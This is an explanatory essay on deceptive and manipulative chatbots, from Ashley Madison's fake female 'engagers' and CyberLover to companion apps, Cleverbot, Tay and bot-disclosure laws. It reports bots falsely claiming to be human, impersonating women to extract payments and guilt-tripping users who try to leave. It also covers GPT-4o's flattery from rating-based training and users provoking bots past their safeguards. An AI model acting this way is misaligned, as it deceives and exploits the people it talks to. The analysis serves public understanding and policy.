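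Most of what people repeated about CyberLover came from either its creators or the security company PC Tools, both of which had something to sell. InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* attributes to the program's creators the claim that it could start ten relationships in 30 minutes. Fried's (2007) *Warning sounded over 'flirting robots'* attributes the same claim to PC Tools, which makes an advertiser's boast look like a security researcher's finding. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General then passed the warning on to the public, citing press reports.

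Nobody in these reports identifies a victim. PC Tools said that CyberLover was already operating in Russian chat forums, but a vice president of the company told Fried that PC Tools had no exact statistics and had learned of the program only that week. According to the seller's website, the program would not go on sale until February. The reports therefore document only that someone advertised such a program and that a security company considered it dangerous.

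The seller denied any connection with fraud and said that the program collected only what people chose to reveal. This is hard to accept, because the website said that buyers could set CyberLover to persuade people to visit a website or top up a mobile phone, and that it stored everything it collected. The seller may not have planned to defraud anybody, but he was offering the means to do so.

### Ashley Madison's fake women

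The evidence is far better for Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people who wanted affairs. Hackers broke into its systems in July 2015 and later published customer records, company e-mails and source code. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took action against the company in 2016.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleged that Ashley Madison had 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female. Staff had built these profiles, which the company called "engagers", from the photographs and details of real members who had been inactive for at least a year. Engagers sent automated replies and stock messages to members without credits, and men had to buy credits before they could write back. Men had no way to tell an engager from a real woman. About five men had signed up in the United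 States for every woman, so without the engagers many of them would have received no messages.

According to Fortune (2016), the company neither admitted nor denied these allegations, but a report it had commissioned from the accountants Ernst & Young confirmed that its programs had impersonated women. As Fortune describes the report, the programs started conversations with paying customers, whereas the FTC describes messages to men without credits. Both are probably right, because Gizmodo's *Ashley Madison Code Shows More Women, and More Bots* found in the leaked code both engagers meant for non-paying "guest" men and a separate bot for customers who had bought a $250 "guaranteed affair".

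Gizmodo also found 70,529 female bot accounts in the leaked database, more than twice the FTC's figure, perhaps because the database included accounts no longer in use by 2014. Bots had sent mail to 20 million of the 31 million men in the database and opened chats with about 11 million. Gizmodo had at first misread these records as the activity of human members and reported that only about 12,000 real women used the site. It withdrew that figure when two readers pointed out that the columns recorded when a bot had last contacted someone.

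The script was crude, and its opening lines included "hi", "u busy?" and "anybody home? lol". One of the programmers explained in a comment that the engagers started at random times so they wouldn't all appear at once.

Neither the FTC nor Gizmodo established how many men paid because of a bot. The FTC alleged only that this happened "in many instances", and a man who received a stock message may have intended to buy credits anyway. The FTC (2016) announced a settlement of about $1.6 million, which also covered the company's poor data security and its failure to delete the records of people who had paid $19 for deletion. The site took an estimated $47.4 million from American customers in 2015, so the payment was less than two weeks of its US revenue.

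### Why simple scripts were enough

Jabberwacky's users often caught it out within minutes, and Ivana and the engagers were no better at conversation. They succeeded because their operators had set them up so that they barely needed to converse. The targets had joined a dating site hoping an attractive stranger would write to them, so they expected such a message and had a reason not to examine it too closely.

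The bots also had to handle only a narrow situation. Messages like "hi" and "u busy?" are normal ways to begin an online chat, though a stranger in a bar who said nothing else would soon seem odd. On Ashley Madison, the deception depended mostly on the payment rule. A man without credits couldn't reply, so the bot had to be convincing for only one message, and he discovered how badly it talked only after he had paid.

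Ivana had to keep up the pretence for months, but by e-mail, where messages arrive days apart and people expect the writer's own news as well as answers. Someone typing to ELIZA could ask ten questions in five minutes and see how it answered each. Epstein may have needed weeks to ask as many, and if Ivana didn't answer one, he could suppose she had overlooked it.

When a bot fails to persuade someone, its operator loses almost nothing. If only one in a thousand of the 11 million men whom Ashley Madison's bots approached had spent $50 as a result, the company would have made $550,000. A human typist couldn't work profitably at that success rate. The number of people a bot contacted therefore doesn't show how convincing it was.

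### What language models change for fraud

Language models can fool people without a narrow situation or slow exchanges. A model could have discussed Putin with Epstein, explained the walk in the snow and asked what the random letters meant. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at the same time, then decide which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when Jones and Bergen told it to play a shy young person who used slang, and ELIZA 23% of the time. GPT-4.5 did much worse without these instructions, so a persona that lowers expectations still helps, as it did with Ivana.

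Scripts were cheap but could not hold a long conversation, so criminals who wanted to win a victim's trust over weeks had to employ people to type. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from operations that befriend people online and then steer them into fake investments. Many workers in this business are trafficking victims. The researchers estimated that 87% of the labour was routine conversation that a model could take over, and found that the operations already used language models widely.

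Twenty-two volunteers also chatted by text for a week with partners they believed to be human. When the partners then made a harmless request, 46% of volunteers complied when the partner was a language model and 18% when it was a person. With so few volunteers, the difference reflects only a few people's choices, and none of them had savings at stake. It is still reasonable to conclude that a model can do this job about as well as the people who do it now, which is enough to make it useful to criminals.

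It is less clear whether models can deceive people who are not already willing. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to about 50%, and the methods that made it more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. But changing someone's view of a policy by a few points is much easier than getting them to send money to a stranger. Deception probably still requires a willing target, though a fluent model may find more people willing.

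Honest users of dating services now also ask models to write their messages to real matches, and Béchard warns that the match may then fall for the AI instead of the person who sent them. An unusually eloquent message is therefore no longer a good way to tell whether the sender is a human or a bot.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Chatbots can manipulate people who know they are talking to a chatbot. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 replies that popular companion apps gave when a user said goodbye. Roughly two in five of them put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something, while others made the companion sound hurt. A few described the companion physically holding the user back.

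The researchers then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults. People who received them sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as people who received an ordinary farewell, partly because people leaving an ordinary chat send almost nothing more. Curiosity and anger kept people talking, not enjoyment, and some stayed to object, but a company that counted messages would have recorded all of this as engagement.

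Laura, the exercise coach, let users choose whether to say they would miss her. The companion apps instead pressured users with clinging farewells, which users had no particular reason to expect from an app they had opened for comfort. The audit can't show whether the developers intended this. A language model can learn such farewells from fiction, or from training that rewards long conversations. But one of the apps, designed for well-being, showed none of this behaviour, so a companion doesn't have to work this way.

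### The Santa bot

People also mislead bots, or at least push them into behaving badly. In December 2006 Microsoft launched a Santa Claus bot on its messaging service. Microsoft's *For a Jolly Good Time, Chat With Santa on Windows Live Messenger* (2006) promised children immediate replies from "the jolly big man himself". The company brought the bot back a year later. In *Microsoft muffles foul-mouthed Santa*, Mintz (2007) reports that a reader of The Register, a British technology site, then complained that Santa had mentioned oral sex when his young nieces invited it to eat pizza. One of the site's writers repeated the invitation until the bot produced a similar line, which ended "but I want to chat about something else".

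Microsoft's spokesman blamed someone who had been "pushing this thing to make it do things it wasn't supposed to do". That describes the journalist fairly, but not the nieces, if the reader's account is accurate. The bot's line reads like a clumsy deflection written for users who made sexual remarks. The bot seems to have correctly followed a badly written rule that classed an offer of pizza as such a remark.

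The line was already in the script, whoever triggered it. The journalist could trigger it repeatedly without changing what the bot said to any child. Because the line was scripted, Microsoft could also find the offending words and delete them. CBS News' *Sexual Santa-bot; Microsoft Surely on the Naughty List* quotes the company's statement that it had removed language from the "automated script", was not completely satisfied with the result, and had decided to discontinue the bot. This suggests that even a script's owner could not be sure what else it contained.

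### Bots that learned from their users

Jabberwacky and Cleverbot had no such script, so anything a user typed could become a reply to somebody else. Tysome mentions that Jabberwacky's program excluded sexual terms as a precaution, but it could still repeat an insult or a lie made of ordinary words.

Cleverbot learned to claim falsely that it was human from users who were telling the truth. When it asked people whether they were human, they answered that they were, and many added that Cleverbot was the bot. Cleverbot then gave the same answers to people who asked it. By 2011 it had held about 65 million conversations, according to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*. Although its website stated that it was a bot, its creator, Rollo Carpenter, told Radiolab that several people a day e-mailed him believing it had connected them to a human.

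Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is a borderline case for a history of older chatbots. Microsoft staff, including comedians, wrote some of its material, while software trained on public data produced other replies. Tay imitated a young American woman and was supposed to learn from the people who talked to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft kills ‘inappropriate’ AI chatbot that learned too much online* (2016), it was posting racist and sexist remarks within hours, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. The company blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users. The computer scientist Kris Hammond said he couldn't believe Microsoft hadn't foreseen the problem.

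Hammond had a point, since Jabberwacky's logs had already shown how people treated a public chatbot. But Tay is less clear evidence of learning than its reputation suggests. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as first parroting offensive messages and later generating its own. Repeating a slur on request involves no learning, and developers can stop it by removing the feature, whereas a bot that goes on to use slurs with strangers has changed in a way that deleting a line of code can't undo. Microsoft never published enough about Tay to show how many of its tweets were of each kind.

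Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, named the production of harmful content by a chatbot the "Tay effect". The paper cites two studies, one by Cercas Curry and Rieser, in which models trained on filtered text still produced toxic or flirtatious text in response to some prompts. It also cites a comparison of safeguards in which the most successful was a second program that checked both sides of the conversation and, when it detected something offensive, substituted a prewritten reply like those used by earlier scripted chatbots.

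Today's language models mostly don't learn from users as directly as Tay was meant to. A conversation doesn't normally change the model itself, so a user who talks it into something affects that conversation, and perhaps the notes saved about them, but not other people. The same was true of the Santa bot, but developers of language models can't find the bad reply beforehand and delete it. Zeng and colleagues found that users still try to get models to break their rules, most often in their first message. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to get past.

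Models do learn from users in bulk, when companies train new versions on their feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it was absurdly flattering. The company said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Millions of people had sincerely approved of replies they liked, which is harder to defend against than an attack by a group of pranksters because there are no attackers to block.

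### Laws that require bots to identify themselves

One response to bots like the engagers is to require them to state that they are machines. California passed an early law of this kind in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law defines a bot as an online account whose posts are all or nearly all automated, so it applies to both scripts and language models.

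The European Union's duty is broader in most respects. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty applies whether or not a sale or election is involved, but not where the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

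The EU rule might not have covered most of the bots in the older cases, because the Act's definition of an AI system leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. The Santa bot was software of this kind, and so, as far as anyone can tell from the leaked code, were Ashley Madison's engagers. Ordinary consumer law would still apply to fake profiles.

Ashley Madison is the case that a disclosure rule would most clearly have prevented, because the company was identifiable, had money to lose and depended on men believing that the messages came from women. But the FTC had not needed a special law to act. In 2014 it took action against JDI Dating, a British company whose invented members, the "Virtual Cupids", flirted with people who then had to pay to reply. JDI had labelled them with a tiny "VC" logo that it explained only in its terms and conditions. The FTC treated this as deception,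 and JDI paid $616,165. A disclosure law therefore adds most by making violations easier to prove. People feel less close to a partner labelled as an AI, which gives companies a reason to make the label small, so the law has to specify how visible it must be.

California's labelling law would have done little for Epstein. Whoever wrote to him was anonymous and probably abroad, and may have been a person sending form letters. He doesn't mention a request for money, so the law might not have applied. Anyone who bought CyberLover to commit fraud was already willing to break the law and would have ignored a labelling rule too, as would criminals who run language models on their own computers.

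Disclosure would not have helped with the bots that users provoked. Tay was openly a machine, which was part of its appeal to the people who baited it. A label on the Santa bot would have told children that they were talking to a bot, which their parents preferred them not to know, and would not have removed the line from its script. Cleverbot carried a label, but some users believed its replies instead. A notice at the top of a page is weak evidence against a bot that keeps insisting it is human, so a useful disclosure rule would also have to stop bots from claiming to be human.

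People who use companion apps already know that they are talking to software. Since January 2026, California has required operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the companion is an AI and that they should take a break. The reminder to take a break at least addresses the amount of use, but it helps little if the companion then pleads with the child to stay. The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing such pleading, because it bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Ten unwanted minutes of conversation probably don't count as significant harm, so a regulator would have to show how the same experience every night affects someone.
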